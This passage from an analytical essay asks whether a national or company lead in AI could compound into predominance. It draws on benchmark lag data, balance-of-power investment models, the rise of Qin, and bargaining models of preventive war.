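| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8 |

The lag roughly doubled from the four months in the first row for 2025. But that was the shortest lag since 2023, so some increase was likely even without an underlying trend.

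The difference in scores follows a similar pattern. In late July 2025, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was 1.6 points behind the best American one. The gap was 7.7 points in mid-December, 6.0 in late January 2026 and 7.8 on April 23, when GPT-5.5 came out. It widened sharply in the second half of 2025 and then stayed about the same until spring. Each score is uncertain by several points, and the uncertainty ranges for the best American and Chinese models in April overlap.

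Epoch also compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an October 2025 analysis. It puts the average gap at 8 points and compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so the same 8 points can mean a lag of four months or of eight, depending on the method. Given that difference, a rise of one month is too small to show much.

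Other measures differ on how close the race is. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. In May, the US government published a test of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one participant objected that only the government can run some of the test's benchmarks, and suspected that a Chinese test would reach the opposite conclusion.

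In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model yet. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Vals AI, an independent tester, found a clearer American lead in October in its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9 percent on its index, and the best Chinese model listed, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, scored 55.2 percent. These results can't show whether the lead is growing, because each describes a single date.

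### Chips, copying and unreleased models

A follower with a nearly equal model may still have far fewer resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A company with ten times the computing power can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model. If AI systems do the research, that company has about ten times the research workforce, a difference that an index of model quality does not measure.

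So far, this disadvantage has set Chinese developers back by months rather than years. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it.

Followers can save computing power in several ways. Training methods improve for everyone, so matching last year's model takes less computing power than it did last year. Followers can also hire experienced researchers or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI discusses both as ways for companies with little computing power to compete. Whether followers can keep catching up depends partly on how much each of these contributes, because a leader could block distillation by keeping its best models private but can't easily stop training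 methods from improving for everyone.

Developers already keep some models private for a time, so lags based on release dates miss part of a lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump in capability, and that the faster pace becomes clear only when METR's chart includes the unreleased models. The missed part of the lead may be small. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) estimates from the same chart that two of the unreleased models were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models from the same dates.

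Anthropic clearly thinks secrecy about methods matters too. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

A small experiment suggests what a follower would lose if it could use only older models. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Fable 5 was available by July, so on this task a follower about five months behind would work at just over half the leader's speed.

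That result comes from a pilot on a single programming task. Research as a whole would probably slow less, because much of it is waiting for experiments to finish. A follower that can buy access to the leader's newest public model also avoids most of the loss.

### Does national output show a divergence?

In January 2026 the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper on whether AI could separate national economies as industrialization did. The title refers to the period when industrializing countries began to grow much faster than the rest of the world, after centuries when most economies grew at similarly slow rates. The paper compares countries by their investment in AI, the performance of their models and how widely people use them. It describes many of these measures as doubling every few months and finds that some countries are clearly ahead.

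This only partly supports the comparison. The Great Divergence was a difference in growth between whole economies, whereas investment and model performance might cause such a difference later. The White House calls AI's future impact uncertain. The paper is also an argument for a policy, and it ends with the steps President Trump is taking to keep the United States in the lead.

AI's effect on national output is still small. Furman estimates that the AI boom has raised US output by about 0.6 percent. If nothing else changed, that would raise the US share of world output from 25 percent to about 25.1 percent. That gain could reverse if construction slowed or share prices fell.

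Growth statistics would be slow to show even a divergence as large as Britain's. If the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output took 150 years, Britain outgrew the world by an average of about 1.4 percentage points a year. The same gap today would raise the US share from 25 to 25.7 percent in two years, a change that an ordinary recession or a shift in exchange rates could easily hide. A country whose output doubled every year would stand out at once, but no country's output is growing nearly that fast.

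### What would compounding look like in the data?

The lag in months is the most common measure of an AI lead, but it is slow to show a change in the leader's pace. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the leader's pace of research suddenly doubles. The follower might keep its old pace, or it might also double its pace once it reaches the capability level where the leader sped up. The table shows the lag and the capability gap in both cases, with the gap measured in months of progress at the old pace.

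| Months since the leader sped up | Follower keeps old pace: lag | Follower keeps old pace: gap | Follower speeds up later: lag | Follower speeds up later: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| 24 | 15.5 | 31 | 7 | 14 |

For the first seven months, the lag does not change in either case, because the follower is still reaching capability levels that the leader reached at the old pace. If the lag then rises steadily, the follower is growing more slowly than the leader. If it stays constant, the follower is repeating the leader's path, and the capability gap grows only if the leader speeds up again.

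If time horizons start doubling faster, the ratio between the leader's horizon and a follower's grows even when the follower's lag in months stays constant. A follower seven months behind has about a quarter of the leader's time horizon if horizons double every 3.6 months, but only about a fifteenth if they double every 1.8 months.

METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025. By April 2026, Chinese developers had matched GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. They may therefore not yet have reached the level at which Anthropic's progress sped up, and we can't tell from their eight-month lag behind GPT-5 whether they will speed up too.

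The capability gap should have changed sooner, but in Epoch's data it was about the same in April as in December. The leading public models also did not improve unusually fast in that period. The top score rose by about 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (20 points in nearly 14 months), and by about 13 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (9 points in eight and a half months).

No public series shows a compounding lead between countries. The widening in late 2025 comes closest, but it lasted less than six months and began before the acceleration METR reports. That acceleration depends partly on models Anthropic had not released, and any lead those models gave Anthropic would not appear in a public index until their release.

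## What changes when actors can invest and grow?

In the examples so far, each actor's stock grew at some rate without the actor having to give anything up. In practice, a state that builds factories has less to spend on its army this year. The chapter *Preventive war* quotes the political scientist Robert Keohane, who called the choice between investing in power and consuming it "a perennial issue of foreign policy."

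Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power*, extended their static model to let actors invest. They found that the largest actor can outgrow all the others combined even when everyone earns the same return on investment, but that the others can always act before this happens. That may not be true outside the model, since they also raise a case in which a growing state conquered all its rivals.

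### Investing while others can attack

The model has two periods. In the first, each actor divides its stock between defense and investment. An actor with stock r that invests p has only r − p to defend itself with for now. By the second period, each invested unit has become 1 + w units, so the actor's stock is

(r − p) + (1 + w)p = r + wp

The growth factor w is the profit on each unit invested. If w = 4, an investment of 10 becomes 50.

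The rules of the static model apply in both periods, so a coalition with more than half of the resources available for fighting can take everything from the rest. An actor that invests too much can be eliminated in the first period, before the investment pays off. An actor that invests too little is safe in the first period but may be so far behind in the second that the others can eliminate it.

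Niou and Ordeshook prove that if the starting distribution is system stable, there is exactly one investment equilibrium, a set of investments in which no actor can do better by changing only its own. Each actor can therefore work out how much the others will invest if it knows their stocks and growth factors.

### How equal returns produce a predominant actor

In their main example, four actors hold 120, 80, 60 and 40 units. No actor has more than 150, half the total, and each of them is essential. In equilibrium, each keeps 40 units for defense and invests the rest.

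The actor with 40 therefore invests nothing. If it kept only 30 while the others kept 40 each, any two of the others would have 80 of the 150 units available for fighting, a majority without it. It would then be inessential, and the others could divide its resources. When all four keep 40, any three have a majority and no two do, so every actor is essential. A larger actor that kept more than 40 would give up growth for safety it doesn't need.

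With w = 4 for everyone, the second period looks like this:

| Stock now | Kept for defense | Invested | Stock in second period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 80 | 440 | 3.7-fold |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 240 | 3-fold |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 140 | 2.3-fold |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | None |

The total is now 860, and the largest actor has more than half of it, although it had no better technology or higher return than the others. Each actor needed 40 units for defense, which left the largest with two thirds of its stock to invest, the second with half, and the third with only a third.

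Whether this is enough depends on the size of the return, w. The largest actor ends up with 120 + 80w and the other three together with 180 + 60w, so the largest becomes predominant if w is above 3. Its share stays below about 57 percent however high the return is, because it makes 80 of the 140 units of investment.

At w = 3, each invested unit grows fourfold. This takes more than 45 years at 3 percent annual growth, but only two years if investments double every year. The faster investments grow, the less time the other actors have between noticing the problem and facing a predominant actor.

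The smallest actor may fall behind here even if it knows everything the leader knows, because it can't safely reduce its defences for long enough to use that knowledge. This mechanism involves neither accelerating growth nor slow copying, which cause the lead to widen in the growth models above.

Protecting small actors could therefore prevent predominance without anyone holding the leader back. If a reliable guarantee against attack let all four actors invest two thirds of their stocks, the largest would still reach 440. But the total would reach 1,100, so the largest actor's share would stay at 40 percent. The model has no outside authority that could give such a guarantee.

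### How the others can stop it

The central result is that no actor becomes predominant from a system-stable start, because the others can always block it first. In the example, the three smaller actors together have 180 units in the first period against the largest actor's 120, so they can attack it while they are still stronger.

But the blocking coalition may also include the largest actor. The three largest can absorb the fourth and divide its 40 units, leaving them with 120, 100 and 80. The largest gains nothing immediately, but it avoids being the target.

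The paper gives 420 as the largest actor's stock in the second period after this move. Its own formula yields 520, because the actor keeps 20 units and turns 100 into 500. The conclusion is still correct, since 520 is less than 590, half the total of 1,180.

Absorbing the fourth actor works because it lets the second and third actors together invest more than the largest. With three actors, each is essential as long as none has more than half, so they can hold smaller reserves. The second and third actors' combined investment rises from 60 units to 120, while the largest actor's rises from 80 to 100.

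The victim, the actor with 40 units, threatened nobody. It was essential, which in the static model was enough to guarantee its survival. That guarantee disappears once the others have to consider growth. Under the 1987 result, the system is safe from a predominant actor, but not every member is sure to survive.

Niou and Ordeshook conclude that only some of the coalitional strategies available to actors involve preventive war, a war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. One peaceful strategy could be to transfer resources. Suppose the largest actor gives 10 units to the smallest, so that the four hold 110, 80, 60 and 50. If each now keeps 50 for defense, the largest invests 60 and the others invest 40 in total. With w = 4, the largest then holds 350 of 700 units, exactly half, which is not enough to defeat the rest. The transfer leaves it with 90 fewer units of future stock,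 but that may be better than facing three actors with 180 units now.

### When growth stops, and when small actors have nowhere to go

An actor with exactly half of all resources has the most to lose by investing. Suppose it has 150 units and three others have 50 each. While it keeps everything ready for defense, the others can't defeat it. If it invests 10 units, it has 140 available against their 150, and together they can defeat it. They have good reason to do so immediately, because if they invest nothing and wait, it will have 190 units against their 150 in the next period.

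The others can't safely invest either. If they put even one unit into growth while the large actor invested nothing, the large actor would have a majority of the resources available for fighting and could take everything. So nobody invests, however high the return. The balance that secures everyone's resources in the static model also prevents growth.

This changes the earlier conclusion that an actor with half of all resources becomes predominant as soon as it grows slightly faster than the rest. That holds only if the actor can grow without weakening its defense. Otherwise, the others get a chance to attack first.

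Small actors can be in a much worse position. Niou and Ordeshook give an example of five actors with 60, 60, 60, 30 and 30 units, where the two small actors may find no safe coalition. All five are essential at the start. Any two of the large actors together have 120 of the 240 units, exactly half, so they need at least one more actor to win.

Suppose each actor keeps 30 units for defense. The three large actors invest 30 each and the small ones invest nothing. If w is 4, the large actors then have 180 each, so any two of them have 360 of the 600 total and no longer need a small partner. Any return above zero has this effect, because any two large actors started with exactly half the total and grow faster than it does.

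The small actors therefore need to act in the first period, but they have few options. Together with one large actor, they have only 120 units, which is not a majority. One of them could join two large actors to eliminate the third large actor and the other small one, and might survive as one of three. The three large actors could also ignore both offers and divide the small actors' 60 units among themselves. A test based only on the leader's share would not detect this danger, because no actor comes close to predominance.

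### Qin, which the others failed to stop

Niou and Ordeshook's own counterexample is Qin, one of seven major states in ancient China, which conquered the other six and founded an empire in 221 BC. Before Qin's rise, the Chinese states had behaved much as balance-of-power theory predicts. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) describes how, over more than three centuries, five states sought domination and all fell back, checked by alliances or their own overexpansion.

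Qin was on the western edge of the system and did not start as the largest state. It lost important territory to its neighbor Wei between 419 and 385 BC. From 356 BC its rulers granted land to all registered men, taxed nearly everything above subsistence, introduced universal conscription, and extended the state's administration down to individual households. Hui notes that Qin copied most of these reforms from other states but applied them more thoroughly.

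These reforms are the part of the case closest to investment in the model. They took time to take effect and increased the resources Qin could use later. But Qin could invest safely for a different reason than the largest actor in the example could. Qin had been weak for so long that it could claim, fairly believably, to be only restoring its place among the great powers.

Hui counts 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC, of which Qin started 11. Between 356 and 221 BC, Qin started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Other states allied in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three defeated Qin but did not do enough damage to stop its rise. Meanwhile, the six other states still fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars.

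Qi Haixia, in *Balancing in Ancient China*, also lists eight coalitions against Qin but counts four of them as successful:

| Date (BC) | Members | Successful? |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | No |
| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Yes |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | No |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Yes |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | No |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Yes |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Yes |
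| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | No |

None of these coalitions included all six of Qin's rivals. In 318 BC, Yan and Chu joined without sending troops. The table shows that five states formed a final coalition in 241 BC, which failed, although Niou and Ordeshook treat the alliance of 247 BC as the last.

In 284 BC, the most damaging coalition of the period, made up of Qin, Han, Zhao, Wei and Yan, attacked the state of Qi and nearly destroyed it. Qi had been the leading power since 341 BC, and Qin had caught up with it only in 288. The attack was ordinary balancing against an expanding state that had frightened its neighbors. But it removed Qin's strongest rival, and a much weaker Qi stayed out of the last three coalitions against Qin.

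In the two-period model, too, the largest actor can belong to the coalition that restores the balance. The model ends after the second period, but in China the competition continued for another six decades, and Qin became the next threat.

### Why the others did not act in time

Part of the reason is that they did not see the danger. According to Hui, Qin was not the obvious main threat until Qi fell in 284 BC, and by then most of the others were too weak to do much about it. Several states had been growing and attacking their neighbors at the same time. Someone comparing them in 300 BC had no equivalent of w to show which one would dominate.

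Qi Haixia argues that Qin also took care not to look threatening. States at the time accepted that a loser might cede cities, but they reacted strongly when one major power tried to annex another. The states of Wei and Qi broke this rule and faced powerful coalitions. Qin took territory piece by piece, and later allied with distant states while attacking nearby ones.

The data support this explanation only partly, and the cases are too few to settle much. Qi Haixia lists 11 coalitions against Wei, Qi and Qin. Four of the five against a state that had violently annexed another large state succeeded, compared with three of the other six. But all of the difference comes from Wei and Qi. Half of the coalitions against Qin succeeded, whether or not it had recently tried to annex a major power.

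Qin was also good at making its rivals distrust each other. In 312 BC it was still weaker than Qi and Chu, which were allies. It offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometer) to leave the alliance. Chu accepted, and Qin then gave it only 6 li. The king of Chu angrily attacked Qin and lost badly, and Qi did not help him. The static model assumes that actors look several moves ahead before accepting an offer like this, and Chu did not.

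By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory. If it had been one of seven equal states when its reforms began 99 years earlier, it would have needed to outgrow the others by only about 1.8 percentage points a year to reach that share. Hui believes that after 257 BC the other six states' combined capabilities no longer matched Qin's.

Even so, an alliance defeated Qin ten years later and drove its army back to the Yellow River. Hui attributes this to unified command under a general from Wei. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. A coalition of weaker states could therefore still win, so size did not decide the outcome as mechanically as in the model. But the coalition's strength depended on a unified command that Qin was able to end by spreading a rumor.

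Another of Qin's rivals tried to exploit the choice between growing and fighting. In 246 BC, by the traditional account, Han sent an engineer to persuade Qin to build a huge irrigation canal, hoping the work would keep Qin too busy to attack. Qin discovered the plan but finished the canal, and the irrigated land made it richer. Han had gained some time in the first period by making its enemy stronger in the second, and Qin conquered Han in 230 BC.

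Most of Qin's rivals had tried similar reforms during its early rise, but repeated defeats then left them with too few resources to rebuild. Qin also killed captured soldiers in large numbers to slow its rivals' recovery. This fits the model well, since an actor that needs all its resources for defense can't invest, so it falls further behind and the next attack is harder to resist.

The theorem says that the other actors can block a growing one, not that they will, so Qin's victory is consistent with it. The other states had chances to stop Qin for decades but failed for ordinary reasons such as greed, bad information and distrust, which weakens the theorem as a forecast. Hui adds that classical Greece, the ancient Middle East, ancient India and the classical Maya world also ended in domination, so Qin can't easily be dismissed as a single exception.

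### Know-how, hidden growth and more than two periods

The blocking strategies require resources that actors can seize or hand over, but a leader that shares its know-how doesn't lose it. In the main example, the largest actor gave away 10 units, which reduced its own stock and increased the smallest actor's, and both changes helped to prevent predominance. Sharing know-how would at most raise the others' return on investment. In the example they already earn the same return as the leader, so sharing would have to raise their return above the leader's. If the leader's growth factor stayed at 4, theirs would have to reach about 4.3 to keep the leader at half of the total. Sharing could help more where the leader is ahead because of better methods, since it would then close a gap in returns.

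Force is also less useful against know-how. A coalition might destroy a leader's data centers, but it couldn't divide the leader's skills among its members as it would divide land, so they would have less to gain from attacking. The leader could also rebuild if its researchers and methods survived.

Hidden growth is a problem because the others have to act in the first period, when they can only predict it. In the main example, the largest actor ends up with 49 percent of all resources if w is 2.5 and 51 percent if w is 3.5. A rival that can't tell which value is right doesn't know whether it needs to act. Estimates of AI progress are too imprecise to distinguish values this close, as METR's wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic shows.

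Secrecy may not keep a growing actor safe. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a model by Debs and Monteiro in which others can't observe an actor's investments. This uncertainty makes preventive war possible whether or not the actor is trying to shift the balance of power. An AI developer or country that grew slowly in secret could therefore face the same suspicion as one that grew fast.

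The model also assumes that investment leaves an actor exposed. This is reasonable for a canal that takes years to build, but less so for computing power if a developer can move the same chips from research to cyber defense within hours. An actor with half of all resources could then invest without giving the others an opening, and the deterrent that stopped its growth would disappear.

With more than two periods, the others would have to block the leader repeatedly. They can do this in principle as long as each new distribution is system stable, because the theorem then applies again. But a block that works by absorbing a small actor leaves fewer actors for the next one. In the main example, the first block leaves three actors. If two of these later absorb the third, each must end up with exactly half of everything, because otherwise one of them is predominant. Neither can then invest without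 exposing itself to the other. Blocks that cut the leader down or make it transfer resources don't use up actors, but they have to succeed every time, because no coalition can stop the leader once it gets past half.

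## When does a rival's growth make fighting now look better than waiting?

In Niou and Ordeshook's models, the stronger coalition always wins and fighting destroys nothing. Real wars are risky and destructive, so a state that can still stop a rising rival has to decide whether a war would be worth it. Bargaining models of war address this choice by including the chance of losing and the damage from fighting, though they usually cover only two sides and leave out coalitions.

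### Why a better deal can fail

Suppose two sides divide a pie of size 1 every year. The pie stands for whatever they dispute, such as territory or influence. One side, the riser, is getting stronger relative to the other, the declining side. If they fight, the riser wins with probability p and the winner takes every pie from then on, but the war destroys a fraction c of each one. Both sides value next year's pie at δ times this year's, where δ is called the discount factor. The whole stream of pies is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ), and the expected values of fighting now are

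riser: p(1 − c)/(1 − δ)

declining side: (1 − p)(1 − c)/(1 − δ)

With p = 1/3, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.96, the stream is worth 25 of this year's pies. Fighting is worth 6.7 pies to the riser and 13.3 to the declining side, and war destroys the other 5. If the balance of power never changed, both would prefer peace under any permanent split that gave the declining side between 53.3 and 73.3 percent of each pie.

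Now suppose both sides know that the riser's chance of winning will double to 2/3 next year. A permanent split of 55 percent for the declining side and 45 percent for the riser is still better for both than war today. But from next year the riser could get the equivalent of 53.3 percent by fighting, so it would no longer accept 45 percent. The riser can credibly offer at most the whole pie this year and 46.7 percent of each later pie. This is worth 12.2 to the declining side, less than the 13.3 it expects from war, so it attacks now.

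In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) described preventive war as a commitment problem. The bargain fails because a side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep today's terms. This can happen even if both sides agree about who is stronger and neither is greedy or misinformed. The declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. It also cannot bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms. If it could, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to attack now.

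Fearon's example is Austria's and Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive Russian policy there, so the promise would have been worth little. Fearon thinks this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it produced the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

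### How large must the shift be?

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) found the same problem in models of coups, secessionist civil wars and wars between states. In each, one side can use force to secure a share of future benefits, and changing circumstances make promises about those benefits unreliable. He derived a general condition under which bargaining must fail, and applied it to three causes of war in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

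War follows when the declining side's war value now, plus the riser's discounted war value next year, exceeds the value of everything there is to divide. No peaceful division can then satisfy both. If p′ is the riser's chance of winning next year, the condition is

(1 − p)(1 − c) + δp′(1 − c) > 1

With the values above, the first term is 0.533, so the second has to exceed 0.467, which requires p′ above 0.608. The riser's chance of winning therefore has to rise from 33 to 61 percent in one year, an increase of 82 percent.

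The threshold depends heavily on how destructive war would be:

| Share of the pie that war destroys | Riser's chance of winning must rise from 33% to at least | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 21% |
| 10% | 46% | 39% |
| 20% | 61% | 82% |
| 30% | 79% | 138% |
| 39% or more | No increase is enough | None |

The risk of war also depends on whether the damage lasts. In Fearon's version, war does damage only once. If the sides are very patient, that damage is tiny compared with an endless stream of pies, so almost any expected shift leads to war. In Powell's version, war shrinks every later pie by a fraction c, and even very patient sides will keep the peace unless the riser's chance of winning jumps by more than c/(1 − c), which is 25 percentage points when c is 0.2.

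Powell shows that an advantage from striking first can cause war in the same way. A side that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If both sides are patient and c = 0.2, bargaining breaks down when attacking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

He also describes how war can start without any shift in power. A state that has to keep paying for forces to deter its rival may find it cheaper to fight a single war than to pay for them indefinitely. The example above leaves out this motive because the declining side spends nothing on defense.

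Powell doubted that economic growth shifts power fast enough to meet his condition for war, though he conceded that realistic values for such simple models are very hard to find. A state that outgrows its rival by 7 percentage points a year takes about ten years to double its resources relative to the rival's, so growth at that pace could hardly raise its chance of winning by 82 percent in a single year.

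### Slow shifts and delayed wars

Comparing only this year with next year understates what the declining side stands to lose if the shift continues. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, studied shifts that last any number of years. His condition replaces the riser's war value next year with its highest discounted war value at any future date. If the peak comes in k years, when the riser's chance of winning is p_k, war follows when

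(1 − p)(1 − c) + δ^k × p_k(1 − c) > 1

This works because the rising side, once it reaches its peak, can always refuse terms that are worse for it than war. Even if it gave the declining side everything the two sides were dividing until then, it could not credibly promise more afterwards than what remains once it has taken as much as war would get it.

With the same starting values, δ^k × p_k has to exceed 0.583. If the shift lasts 12 years, δ^12 is 0.613, so the riser's final chance of winning has to be at least 95 percent. To reach that level from 33 percent, its chance of winning has to grow by about 9.1 percent a year.

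| Length of the shift | Yearly rise needed | Riser's final chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 61% |
| 2 years | 38% | 63% |
| 5 years | 17% | 72% |
| 10 years | 10% | 88% |
| 12 years | 9% | 95% |
| 13 years | 8.7% | 99% |

A shift that takes 14 years or more to reach its peak can't meet the condition at the start, because the declining side discounts the peak too heavily.

Krainin's reply greatly weakens Powell's objection but doesn't fully answer it. A rise of 9 percent a year is far less extreme than a jump of 82 percent, but it has to continue for 12 years, until the riser is almost certain to win. If war destroyed only 10 percent of the pie, a rise of 5.8 percent a year would be enough, but it would have to last 19 years.

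Krainin also shows that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose the riser's chance of winning will stay at 33 percent for ten years and then rise by 9.2 percent a year for 12 years. In year 0 the peak is 22 years away, and the riser's discounted chance of winning at the peak is 0.39, below the 0.583 needed for war. By year 10 this discounted chance has risen to 0.587, and the declining side attacks. Both sides could foresee this war in year 0, but neither would gain by starting it then, because every year of peace saves a fifth of that year's pie.

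More generally, the riser can delay a war by giving up most or all of the current pie. With these values, the declining side gains by waiting another year, even if it plans to fight then, as long as the riser's chance of winning will increase by less than about 2.4 percentage points in that time. A long peace between a rising state and a declining one is therefore weak evidence that the shift in power is harmless, because the shift may be about to speed up.

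### When the riser chooses whether to grow

In these models, neither side chooses the shift in power. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large, rapid shifts result from decisions to build up military power, not from economic growth. For example, Political Violence at a Glance notes that Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered their growth a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would have completely changed the relationship between the two countries.

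The threat of war can deter a riser from building up if the riser has a choice and the declining side can see the build-up before it takes effect. Suppose the riser currently gets 40 percent of each pie, which gives it 10 in total, and a build-up would double its chance of winning a war from 1/3 to 2/3. If the declining side sees the build-up, it will attack, leaving the riser with an expected 6.7. The riser therefore doesn't build up, and there is no war. This result is more hopeful than Powell's, but peace depends on the riser staying weak.

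A hidden build-up is more tempting. If the riser completes it undetected, it can demand 53.3 percent from next year on, which raises the value of its position from 10 to about 13.2. The declining side knows this and may attack on suspicion, even if the riser is not arming.

The better the declining side's current deal, the more suspicion it will tolerate before attacking. A permanent 60 percent of the pie is worth 15 to it, compared with 13.3 for war and 11.8 for waiting if the riser is secretly arming. It therefore attacks if it thinks secret arming is more than 52 percent likely. If its share is 55 percent, that threshold falls to 21 percent. A riser that isn't secretly arming could therefore make itself safer by offering better terms than it would need to if its rival could verify this.

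Debs and Monteiro's main case is the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop a nuclear program that did not exist. The political scientist David Lake objected that there was too little uncertainty to explain the war, because nearly everyone, including the whole Bush administration, was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. His objection weakens the case as an example of leaders weighing uncertain evidence. But they could be that confident and still be wrong only because they could not directly observe what Iraq was doing.

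### A laboratory test

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem on 470 students at a Chinese university. In each of 20 rounds, two players divided 10 tokens and then, if they hadn't fought, another 10. The rising player proposed each split, and the declining player could accept it or fight for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage but only a 30 percent chance in the second.

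Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so the theory predicts war every time. If the declining player's initial chance of winning is 70 percent, fighting is worth 9 tokens, so an offer of 9 or 10 is enough and the theory predicts peace.

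Other versions let the rising player make a binding promise about the second stage, let the players chat for two minutes before each round, kept the same pair together for all 20 rounds, or changed the cost of fighting.

| Version | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift (70% chance at first) | Peace | 41.0% |
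| Binding promises | Peace | 44.3% |
| Chat before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same pair for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

Players clearly understood the commitment problem. In the basic game, rising players offered all 10 tokens in more than half of their first-stage offers, but they offered less than half a token on average in the second stage. Declining players ignored non-binding promises about the second stage. As predicted, war was less common when the power shift was smaller, when promises were binding, or when fighting cost more.

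The predictions were much less accurate about how often players would fight. War was predicted to be certain in the basic game, but almost half of the declining players avoided it. Some probably preferred a safe 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, and others may have accepted 10 because it was half of the total. When fighting cost only 1 token and was worth 15 on average, about 65 percent fought even after an offer of 10.

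Binding promises helped less than one might expect, partly because rising players often promised too little. In 42 percent of cases they offered less than the 11 tokens needed over the two stages, and about 60 percent of those offers led to war. About 32 percent of declining players fought even when they were offered 11 or more.

Chatting reduced fighting more than binding promises did, even though it didn't change the payoffs or what players could enforce. One reason was that players who chatted could agree on an even split in both stages. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66 percent of the time without chat, but only 31 percent of the time with it.

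These results support the theory's account of what makes preventive war more or less likely, but not its claim that war is inevitable above a threshold. Students playing for about $10 may also take risks that governments would not, and losing could not eliminate a player from the experiment.

### Would an AI lead meet the conditions?

Applying the conditions to AI requires turning a gap in growth rates into a chance of winning. The simplest assumption is that each side's chance equals its share of their combined resources. A rising power with half its rival's resources then starts with a 33 percent chance, as in the examples above.

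If the riser grows at 10 percent a year and its rival at 3 percent, Krainin's condition for preventive war is not close to being met. The rival would attack only if war destroyed less than about half a percent of what the two sides are fighting over. If war would destroy 20 percent, the riser would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival for nine years to give the rival a reason to attack. In this model, growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, Moll and Imas's baseline, therefore would not create a reason for preventive war, but an economy that doubled every year or two easily could.

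AI might also shift military power without first making the whole economy larger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies Powell's problem to a future in which the United States has far more powerful AI than its rivals. It considers a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the United States secure its preferred outcomes in every area and keep that position indefinitely. Other governments might fear that the United States would use this advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls trampling.

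Such an advantage differs from ordinary growth because it would also keep the riser's losses in a later war small. In the calculations above, war destroys as much later as it does now, which protects the declining side even after it becomes weak. A riser certain to win would still leave its rival up to 20 percent of each pie rather than lose that much by fighting. That is why no shift in the first table leads to war once war destroys 39 percent or more.

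If the riser could win next year with certainty and without losses, this protection would disappear. The declining side would get at most one more pie by waiting, so it would prefer to fight now unless war destroyed more than 94 percent of everything. The expected losses from a later war may therefore matter more than how fast the riser grows.

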